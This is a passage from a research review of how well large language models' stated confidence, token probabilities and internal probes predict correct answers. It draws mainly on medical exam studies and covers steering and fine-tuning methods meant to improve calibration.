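People who see only a model's text cannot run any of these controls, but they can ask the model how sure it is, and it will usually give a number. Nearly all studies of these numbers use questions with a settled correct answer, so they do not test whether stated confidence tracks the strength of the evidence.

### Stated confidence and token probability on exam questions

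In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They asked each model for the letter of the correct option and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the letter it wrote. They calculated one AUROC for the confidence ratings and another for the probabilities.

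| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The models stated high confidence whether they were right or wrong. Median stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and each model's ratings varied little. Token probabilities were also high but varied more. When a model answered incorrectly, it had often divided its probability among several options.

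Even with GPT-4o, the best model in the study, a reviewer would find more errors with fewer checks by using token probability instead of stated confidence. About 110 of every 1,000 GPT-4o answers were wrong. At the cut-offs that best separated right from wrong, a reviewer using stated confidence would check about 380 of the 1,000 answers and find 81 errors. A reviewer using token probability would check about 280 and find 96. The researchers chose both cut-offs on the same questions they used to test them, so both results are slightly better than they would be on new questions.

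Token probability has a smaller advantage over stated confidence when both are judged as estimates of the chance that an answer is right. GPT-4o's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. Assigning 89% confidence to every answer would also have scored about 0.10, because GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right.

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The format also favours token probability, since the whole answer is a single letter. Even so, token probability did poorly for small models on exam questions from mainland China, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

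### Do newer models do better?

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and five other closed models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered and then rated its certainty. The average calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for the older GPT-4o.

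Calibration errors this small are easy to get when a model is nearly always right. GPT-5's accuracy averaged 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across specialties. If it had stated 91% confidence in every answer, its average calibration error would have been at most about 0.043, lower than its actual 0.063. Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their study does not show whether GPT-5's confidence ratings help identify its wrong answers.

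In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) tested how well stated confidence predicts correct answers in two models released in 2026. They hid the answer options, let the model reason in free text, showed it its own reasoning and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. Software chose the option closest to the model's reasoning, and the AUROC measures how well the stated confidence predicted whether that choice was right. On MedQA, the set of US licensing questions that Bentegeac and colleagues also used, the AUROC was 0.751 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.787 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both are clearly better than any result in the 2025 study, although the prompts differ too much for a direct comparison. Some answers counted as wrong may also be the software's errors rather than the model's.

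Gemini's result is fragile. Its AUROC fell to 0.59 when the researchers removed the fixed list of options and compared the answers with possibilities proposed by another model, while Claude's held at 0.76. This free-text format is closer to how people use these models. Stated confidence added information beyond the study's other two measures in only six of the 18 combinations of test, model and proposer.

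For at least some strong models, stated confidence is now informative enough to help rank answers on some medical tests, but how informative it is depends on the model and the format.

### Reliability varies with the specialty and the question

An average over a whole exam can also hide large differences between topics. In the study by Boie and colleagues, the average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. This is a concern because much of preventive medicine involves judging how far to trust modest or conflicting evidence. The models were also least accurate in that specialty, and the researchers did not control for question difficulty, so harder questions may explain part of the higher error.

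In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, sorted into six types such as diagnosis, treatment and procedures. The models wrote full answers instead of single letters, and the researchers compared several ways of estimating confidence. Stated confidence was more reliable in larger models. The best method overall was semantic entropy, which here measures how widely ten repeated answers are spread across the options.

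The breakdown by specialty and question type measures confidence using semantic entropy rather than the number a model states. No model was best across all specialties and question types. On questions about procedures, the biomedical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate, at 71.5%, but its confidence was the least reliable. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered only 51% of questions correctly, but its confidence was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

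A hospital that compares models only on accuracy could easily choose the wrong one. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was correct about 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama's confidence was better calibrated.

Token probability lost much of its advantage in this study. For the two models trained to reason before answering, the average token probability over the whole answer had AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.74, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for semantic entropy. Most tokens in a long answer are ordinary connecting words, whose probabilities are only weakly related to whether the diagnosis is right.

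### Stated confidence barely follows token probability

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence roughly reflects its token probabilities, using 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The main comparison used eight tasks with fixed answer options, ranging from grammar to logic, and none was specifically medical. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared each rating with the probability of the chosen option.

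Across individual questions, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities averaged 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.48 when the researchers first averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt. A model may therefore state more confidence on tasks where its token probabilities are high, but this does little to help someone decide which answers within a task to check.

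The study also compared base models, which are trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models generally stated higher confidence and were worse calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for base models. Most products use instruction-tuned models, so ordinary users get the less accurate confidence estimates.

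Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to the narrow range of the ratings. If a model rates nearly every answer 8 or 10, the ratings cannot reflect smaller differences in probability. Remarks in the prompt, such as praise or criticism, could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities.

A stronger correlation would not have proved that the ratings were right, because token probabilities can also be wrong. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, the two measures agreed unusually well even though accuracy was low. The researchers suggest that both may have reflected how familiar the names looked.

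### The abstention experiment

If stated confidence tracks neither correctness nor token probability very well, it may instead reflect how likely the model is to keep its answer. Kumaran (2026) proposes this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The experiment has four steps.

1. The model answers a question, usually by choosing an option. Kumaran records the option's token probability and rescales it using a separate set of questions.
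2. In a separate prompt, the model rates its confidence in the answer. Nothing so far mentions abstaining.
3. The model then sees its answer again and must either commit to it, in which case a fictitious user will see it, or replace it with "I don't know".
4. Kumaran calculates two AUROCs for each measure of confidence. One shows how well it predicts whether the answer was right, and the other how well it predicts whether the model committed.

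The quantity of interest is the difference between them:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Stated confidence predicted what the model would do next much better than it predicted whether the model was right. The average difference was +0.16 across 46 combinations of eight models, four sets of general-knowledge and science questions, two prompts and two rating scales. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero. An earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token probability.

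Stated confidence could predict abstention much better than it predicts correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 60%. Stated confidence would then predict abstention perfectly, but it would predict correctness less well, because some answers rated 90% are wrong and some rated 50% are right.

Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder predicted commitment with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither. In the reverse test, the part of token probability that stated confidence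 could not predict still predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63).

This makes the commitment account plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits. A model might misjudge an answer in the same way when rating its confidence and when deciding whether to commit. That shared error would link confidence to commitment but not to correctness, even if both responses were attempts to judge correctness. A sincere person who is bad at judging their own knowledge would produce the same data, since their stated confidence would predict their bets better than it predicted whether they won. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. Under either explanation, high stated confidence means that the model will probably stand by the answer, and it is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

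Activations from one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, support the behavioural result. Kumaran trained linear probes on activations from just after the model answered and before it saw the question about abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Stated confidence and token probability combined did about as well, so these activations added almost no information about correctness. On activations from before the model answered, the same kind of probe predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.68, so question difficulty alone does not explain the 0.94.

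### Confidence improves after reasoning

Most of the weak results come from models that state a number immediately. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested the effect of making a model reason first. The study used 270 general questions and controlled how much DeepSeek R1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote before answering. When the model stopped too early, software added "Wait" to make it continue.

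Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. After 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones, which is still far too high.

The clearest evidence comes from the 126 questions that required only recalling a fact. About 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed the model's accuracy on these (51% to 53%), but its confidence became a much better guide to which answers were wrong, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers without reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.89.

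A plausible explanation is that reasoning brings alternatives into the text. If the model writes "Cambridge", then considers London and returns to Cambridge, its later rating can reflect the hesitation. Podolak and Verma found that a separate model could recover similar confidence levels from the reasoning alone. Testoni and Calixto similarly used three features of the reasoning to predict errors in medical answers: its length, the number of questions the model asked itself, and the number of times it wrote "Wait". After training on labelled answers, this simple method had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77 for the two reasoning models.

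Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report until it has explored the alternatives in writing. Their results don't establish this, because a model that gives a poor confidence rating without reasoning might still have useful information in its activations that it failed to state.

Reasoning doesn't remove the pull towards commitment either. Four of Kumaran's eight models reasoned before answering, and their median difference was +0.16, against +0.13 for the others on the same rating scale. But in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two measures in reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer in the preceding text before it writes the final letter, so the probability of that letter reveals little about earlier doubts. The advice to prefer token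 probability, which was sound for the models of 2024, therefore doesn't necessarily apply to models that reason.

### Can a model tell that a patient record is insufficient?

Exam questions contain everything needed to answer them, but real patient records often do not. To be useful, a model's stated confidence should be low when an essential test is missing and rise when the result arrives. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested this in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* by showing models different parts of the same record. They used 200 emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases and 209 diagnostic cases from MedQA. Every version included the patient's history, and they added different combinations of the physical examination, imaging and other tests.

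For each version, a model attempted the diagnosis ten times, and its success rate became the target. The researchers then compared three measures of confidence, all taken before the model answered:

- the probability of success that the model stated
- the token probability of choosing "answer now" over "seek more information"
- the same token probability after training to match the success rates

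The stated probability had an AUROC of 0.77 on both sets of cases for Qwen3.8-27B, and of 0.69 and 0.65 for Kimi K2.6. The untrained token probability was about as good, at 0.79 and 0.74 for Qwen and 0.69 and 0.71 for Kimi. After training, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.86.

Those scores pool many patients, so a model can do fairly well by stating lower confidence on hard cases. The more relevant test is whether confidence changes correctly as evidence is added for the same patient. On this test, the correlation between the change in stated confidence and the change in success was only 0.22 to 0.37 for these two models. Training raised it to between 0.45 and 0.49, so even after training, confidence followed the evidence only moderately well.

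In one case, a two-day-old boy has bilious vomiting and has not passed stool. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray suggests an obstruction, but only a biopsy confirms the cause. The results are for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Token probability, untrained | Token probability, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
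| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model stated that it was almost certain it could answer from the history alone, although it was right in only two of ten attempts. After training, its stated confidence rose sharply when the biopsy was added. With the history alone, its confidence was still too high, at 0.50 against a success rate of 0.20.

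This test counts a record as sufficient if the model tends to reach the right answer from it. A clinician would set a stricter standard. With only four diseases to choose from, a model can often guess correctly from an emergency patient's history, but a surgeon would still want the scan before operating.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that even highly accurate models often answered medical multiple-choice questions when they should have abstained. Giving models an explicit option to abstain helped far more than altering the questions. Using larger models or more elaborate prompts helped little.

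### What readers infer from an answer

Many answers include no confidence rating, so readers judge reliability from the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read models' answers with their usual explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. People's estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

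The usual explanations therefore failed to convey information about reliability available from the model. The comparison alone does not show that reading an explanation raised people's confidence, since they might have trusted an answer without one just as much.

Asking the models to add a rating would not necessarily have helped. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models on explanations written for patients and found a correlation of at most 0.124 between stated certainty and accuracy. GPT-4o mini's rate of high-confidence errors was 16%. Boie and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which explicit uncertainty reduced people's overreliance on a model's answers, but this protects patients only if the model expresses doubt about the answers that are wrong.

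## Why does the signal not reach the answer, and can that be corrected?

If a model's scores for possible next tokens still carry the information that a probe finds in its activations, the information is lost only in the last step, when the scores are turned into an answer, and a small adjustment might recover it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) traces one kind of judgement from the activations to the written answer.

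### A model that always answers YES

Each item in the study gives premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model answers YES or NO when asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid, and the rest contain one edit that makes them invalid, usually an added or removed "not". Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right half the time.

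A linear probe on the same model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The items come from 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure it had not trained on. For 73 invalid conclusions that use almost exactly the same words as the valid ones, the AUROC was still 0.90, so vocabulary cannot explain the whole result.

Some of the signal reflects plausibility rather than logic. A probe reached 0.82 even without the premises, presumably because negating a sensible sentence often makes it sound odd. The premises mattered most when the edit swapped two roles in a sentence. On those items the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

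The researchers then looked at the output scores. They took the model's raw score for YES and subtracted its raw score for NO:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

The model answers YES whenever *m* is above zero, and it answered YES every time. Yet ranking the conclusions by *m* gave an AUROC of 0.89 without any probe or training, so most of the information had reached the output.

### Repairing the answers with one number

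Ten invented items show how this can happen.

| Conclusions | Values of *m* |
| --- | --- |
| Valid | 4.6, 3.9, 3.5, 3.1, 2.4 |
| Invalid | 3.3, 2.7, 2.2, 1.8, 1.5 |

All ten values are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and is right five times. Even the lowest value, 1.5, means YES is over four times as likely as NO. But in 22 of the 25 pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher value, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2.9 doesn't change the order of the items, but now only four valid conclusions and one invalid one get a YES, so eight of the ten answers are right.

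In the real data, the average *m* was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

That knowledge is often missing in practice. A hospital using this method to flag weak evidence would need access to the token scores and some labelled claims, or at least a rough idea of how many claims are weak. The threshold also depends on the prompt. When the researchers reused a threshold with a differently worded prompt whose offset was about two standard deviations away, accuracy was only 63% to 75%.

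Worked examples in the prompt have much the same effect and don't require access to the scores. With four examples, the model answered 81.4% of questions correctly. The average *m* moved almost exactly to the threshold, while the AUROC of *m* barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). The examples seem to have corrected the model's lean towards YES without teaching it much logic. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

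Tayebi Arasteh's eight examples had little effect on how well models ranked the evidence, which suggests that a misplaced threshold was not the main problem there.

### Larger models fail in a different way

The lean towards YES disappears in larger models from the same family, but another problem appears.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
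| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of *m* | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model does worse than the 4-billion one in free-form answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contain neither YES nor NO, and the study counts these as wrong. It answers 93.7% of the rest correctly. Villuri and colleagues report that reading *m* with a fitted threshold raises the model's accuracy to 94.2%. But restricting the model to the two words gives 94.3%, so the fitted threshold adds nothing at this size. The wording of answers inflated the triage gap in a similar way.

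The researchers conclude that little information stays hidden, since the probe's lead over *m* shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008. However, the larger models leave less room for a lead because *m* makes fewer errors in them. At 0.6 billion parameters, *m* puts 11.3% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe 3.6%. At 8 billion, the figures are 2.0% and about 1.1%, a difference barely larger than sampling error. On the 82 items that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time.

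### Three cases, three remedies

Comparing the probe with the output scores helps to show what has gone wrong when a model's answers are no better than chance.

| Case | Probe | Output scores | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misplaced threshold | Ranks well | Rank well | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Signal the output does not read | Ranks well | Near chance | Access to activations, or further training |
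| No signal | Near chance | Near chance | More information, more reasoning or a better model |

The small model's failure on the logic questions is mostly due to a misplaced threshold. As an example with no signal, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. After four to six moves, the AUROC was only 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the output scores. After two or three moves, it was 0.70 for the probe and 0.59 for the output scores. This second result is the study's closest example, though a weak one, of an internal signal that is not reflected in the output.

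Some failures fit none of the three. When the prompt instructed the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, the AUROC of its output scores fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the scores ranked almost every pair of valid and invalid cases in the wrong order. Swapping the labels would correct this, but changing the threshold would not.

The medical studies mostly lack the measurements needed to apply this scheme. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the grades that models wrote but not their scores for the four grade words. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared probes with option probabilities on medical images, and the probes still did much better. But they took the most probable option as the answer, so a consistent lean towards "yes" could account for part of the remaining gap. Fitting a threshold to the yes-or-no pathology questions would test this with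 little effort.

The yes/no study used synthetic questions and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. Ten visible features of that text, such as its length and completeness, predicted which conclusions were right at least as well as the probes did.

### Accuracy and stated confidence lie in different directions

Stated confidence may fail for a different reason. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two kinds of probe on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one to predict how often the model will answer a question correctly over 50 attempts and the other to predict the confidence number it will write. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the second up to 85%. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed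 below 0.04 at every layer.

Such a small cosine proves little by itself, as with the directions for truth and evidence grade, so Miao and Ungar ran stronger checks. They found ten directions for each property, removed the confidence directions from the activations, and trained the accuracy probe again. The retrained probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. When they removed the accuracy directions instead, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99%.

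Perpendicular directions can still carry related information. Height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes, yet taller people tend to weigh more. In Miao and Ungar's data, the best-matched combinations of the two sets of directions had a correlation of up to 0.40. Ji, Yu and colleagues similarly found a moderate correlation between the uncertainty in a model's wording and its actual uncertainty in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. Stated confidence therefore seems to carry some information about accuracy, but the model does not simply report its value along the direction that best predicts accuracy.

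The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two differences reached +0.26 when they asked the model only for a rating, and −0.63 when they asked for a rating and a solution together. They call this "reasoning contamination", but written reasoning can't be the cause, because they asked for the rating first and recorded the activations before the model wrote anything. The result doesn't contradict Podolak and Verma, who found that confidence improves when a model reasons before rating itself.

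### Confidence stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied when Gemma 3 27B computes the confidence it states. The text contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer. A token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so any information about confidence in the activations at the line break can't depend on the request.

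Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at the line break from an answer the model had rated low into one it had rated high. The second answer's rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect, and copying the activations at the next token had no comparable effect. They conclude that the model evaluates an answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result at the line break, and retrieves it when asked. Stored confidence is probably only part of the process, because restoring the line-break activations in a deliberately corrupted run brought back only some of the original confidence.

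Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, instead attribute overconfidence to models failing to base their confidence on their own answers. But Gemma's confidence depended on the answer, since it dropped to the lowest level when researchers hid the answer's content. Both findings could be true if confidence depends heavily on whether there is an answer and only weakly on which answer it is, but neither experiment tests this.

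*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether the stored signal contains more than the model reports. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer. The model accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

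A probe on the activations at the line break predicted these verdicts better than any measure visible from outside the model. In predicting which wrong answers the model would reject, the best combination of visible measures had an AUROC of 0.72. The paper reports two AUROCs for the probe, 0.89 and 0.96. The probe also weakly predicted which errors the model would correct. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe's AUROC was 0.61, while the visible measures did no better than chance.

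These probes mostly predict the model's later verdict, which is often mistaken. Even if the model had reported the stored signal perfectly, it would still have passed most of the errors as correct. This fits the abstention experiment, in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right.

The follow-up also has a clear example of information that probes can read but the model does not use. When the researchers hid the answer's content, the model lost almost all of its ability to detect errors. Restoring the activations at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Probes could read similar information at later tokens, but restoring the activations there had no effect.

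### Does training cause the gap?

A common explanation is that developers train models on human preferences. Raters reward fluent, confident and agreeable answers without seeing the activations. Training changes the activations only in ways that affect the output the raters judge, so a model could learn to write confident answers while its activations still contain signs of error.

Villuri and colleagues begin with this idea, but their results are evidence against preference training as the source of the YES problem. In this case, model size mattered more. The 0.6-billion-parameter model already answered YES to nearly everything before any preference training, with an average *m* 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold. The 4-billion-parameter model had no such lean at that stage and was right 91% of the time.

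The case is stronger for stated confidence. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a common kind of reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gets one point for each correct answer. Its average reward is 0.6 points whether it states 60% confidence or 99%, so this reward does not train it to state its confidence accurately.

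*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning improved task performance more but produced extremely overconfident models. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, state that training on human preferences significantly worsens calibration. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is consistent with these findings.

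*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* found that fine-tuning on material a model already knows makes it overconfident, even when the training doesn't reward pleasing people. But *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence was a better guide to its uncertainty after instruction tuning than before.

It is fairly well established that the type of training affects how confident a model sounds. None of these studies varied how strongly raters favoured agreeable answers and then measured both the activations and the stated answers, so it is still a conjecture that rewarding agreeable answers causes the gap between the two.

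### A warning does not supply the right answer

Researchers have tried to use internal signals to improve both answers and stated confidence, but attempts to improve answers have mostly failed. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems. On 200 new problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. Stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

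Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways to turn the signal into better answers:

- Steering away from the error direction gained at most 4 percentage points, and strong steering made the smaller model worse.
- Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions gave 62% accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer.
- Asking the model to try again every time lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the answer was known to be wrong raised it by 1 point.
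- Copying activations from correct solutions into new attempts never helped, and at one setting accuracy fell to zero.

The four attempts to correct triage answers did little better. A signal that an answer is probably wrong does not show which answer is right. On trivia questions, Xi and colleagues' probe was good at identifying which questions the model could answer, but much worse at picking the right answer from several attempts at the same question (an AUROC of about 0.65).

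### Steering the stated confidence

For stated confidence, a warning is enough. Miao and Ungar steered stated confidence by adding a direction built from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations. Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 65% without steering, 23% at a strength of −0.75 and 99% at +0.75. Steering along the evidence-grade direction had no such effect.

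They then used software to choose a strength for each question that should make the stated number match a probe's estimate. Suppose the probe gives a 40% chance of a correct answer. Mistral states about 23% on average at a strength of −0.75 and 51% at −0.5, so a strength of about −0.6 should produce 40%.

| Model | Calibration error before steering | After steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
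| Mistral-7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

These improvements are large, but the method is impractical because it averages 50 ratings for each question and needs a separate run to produce the answer. Anyone who can steer a model can also read the probe, and could show users the probe's estimate directly. Miao and Ungar don't compare the steered confidence with that simpler option. Their results are stronger evidence that stated confidence can be controlled than that steering is a good way to give users a confidence estimate.

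### Training a model to state its own success rate

Fine-tuning could avoid this problem by training the model to state a better confidence number without outside help. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The confidence stated in each training example rose in steps with the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

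Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the targets count correct answers and not just matching ones, so they require an answer key.

The registered experiment failed. To avoid training on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of those had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to write 95% every time. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

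In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning the format. The model stated 95% confidence for about half of its answers and 5% for nearly all the others. The first group was right 77% of the time and the second 22%, so the stated confidence was useful for sorting answers but still far too extreme.

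Accuracy fell to 49.7%, about the same drop as in the first version, which left wrong answers out of the training. Including them is therefore probably not the main reason for the drop, though *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) warns that doing so may lower accuracy in this kind of training. The result comes from one small model and one training run, and Cacioli describes it as exploratory.

### Training a model to state the probe's reading

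The targets can also come from a probe. Cacioli's *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) fine-tuned eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on such targets. In the models with 7 to 32 billion, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers. At 70 billion, the method closed 66% of the gap, and only in the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence values. In a further test that transplanted activations at the point where the model states its confidence, about 83% of answers stayed the same. Cacioli takes this result as evidence that the information is present but poorly routed to the output.

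Xi and colleagues tested a similar method against several alternatives. They sampled 20 responses to each training question, used a probe to score each response just before its final answer, and replaced the confidence stated in the response with that score. For example, when Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first UK city to be European City of Culture, it stated 85% confidence. The probe gave 66%, so they changed both mentions of 85% to 66% and left the wrong answer in place. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 such responses.

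The table shows results on three sets of factual questions that the researchers did not use for training.

| Source of Qwen3-14B's confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original confidence, rescaled | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Training on success rates | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Training on probe scores | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Training on probe scores averaged by question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

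The relabelling reduced the calibration error, since the same fine-tuning with the original confidence numbers left it at 0.522. Accuracy rose slightly, from 25.8% to 27.9%.

*ConfTuner* (2025) gets close to the same result without reading any activations. It trains the stated number against the correct outcome using a version of the Brier score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected penalty is

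$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average, and stating 95% costs about 0.36. *Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic penalty with the same property in reinforcement learning. Unlike a reward for correct answers alone, both give the model a reason to state an accurate number.

ConfTuner ranked answers better than training on probe scores did, though its calibration error was slightly higher. Its main weakness was that when a response gave a confidence both during the reasoning and at the end, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Xi and colleagues' method. Such responses would confuse readers, but the comparison also means a developer with enough labelled answers may not need a probe to improve stated confidence.

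Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model detects confident misconceptions. When a model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. The tests cover only short answers with a clear answer key, on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

None of these methods has taught a model to state how strong the evidence for a claim is. Using a probe to teach this would work only as well as the probe's labels. With Tayebi Arasteh's labels, the model would mostly learn to write "low" or "moderate" according to Trialstreamer's computed ranking of bias, and readers could not distinguish its answers from real GRADE ratings.

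## How do summaries of clinical evidence misstate certainty?

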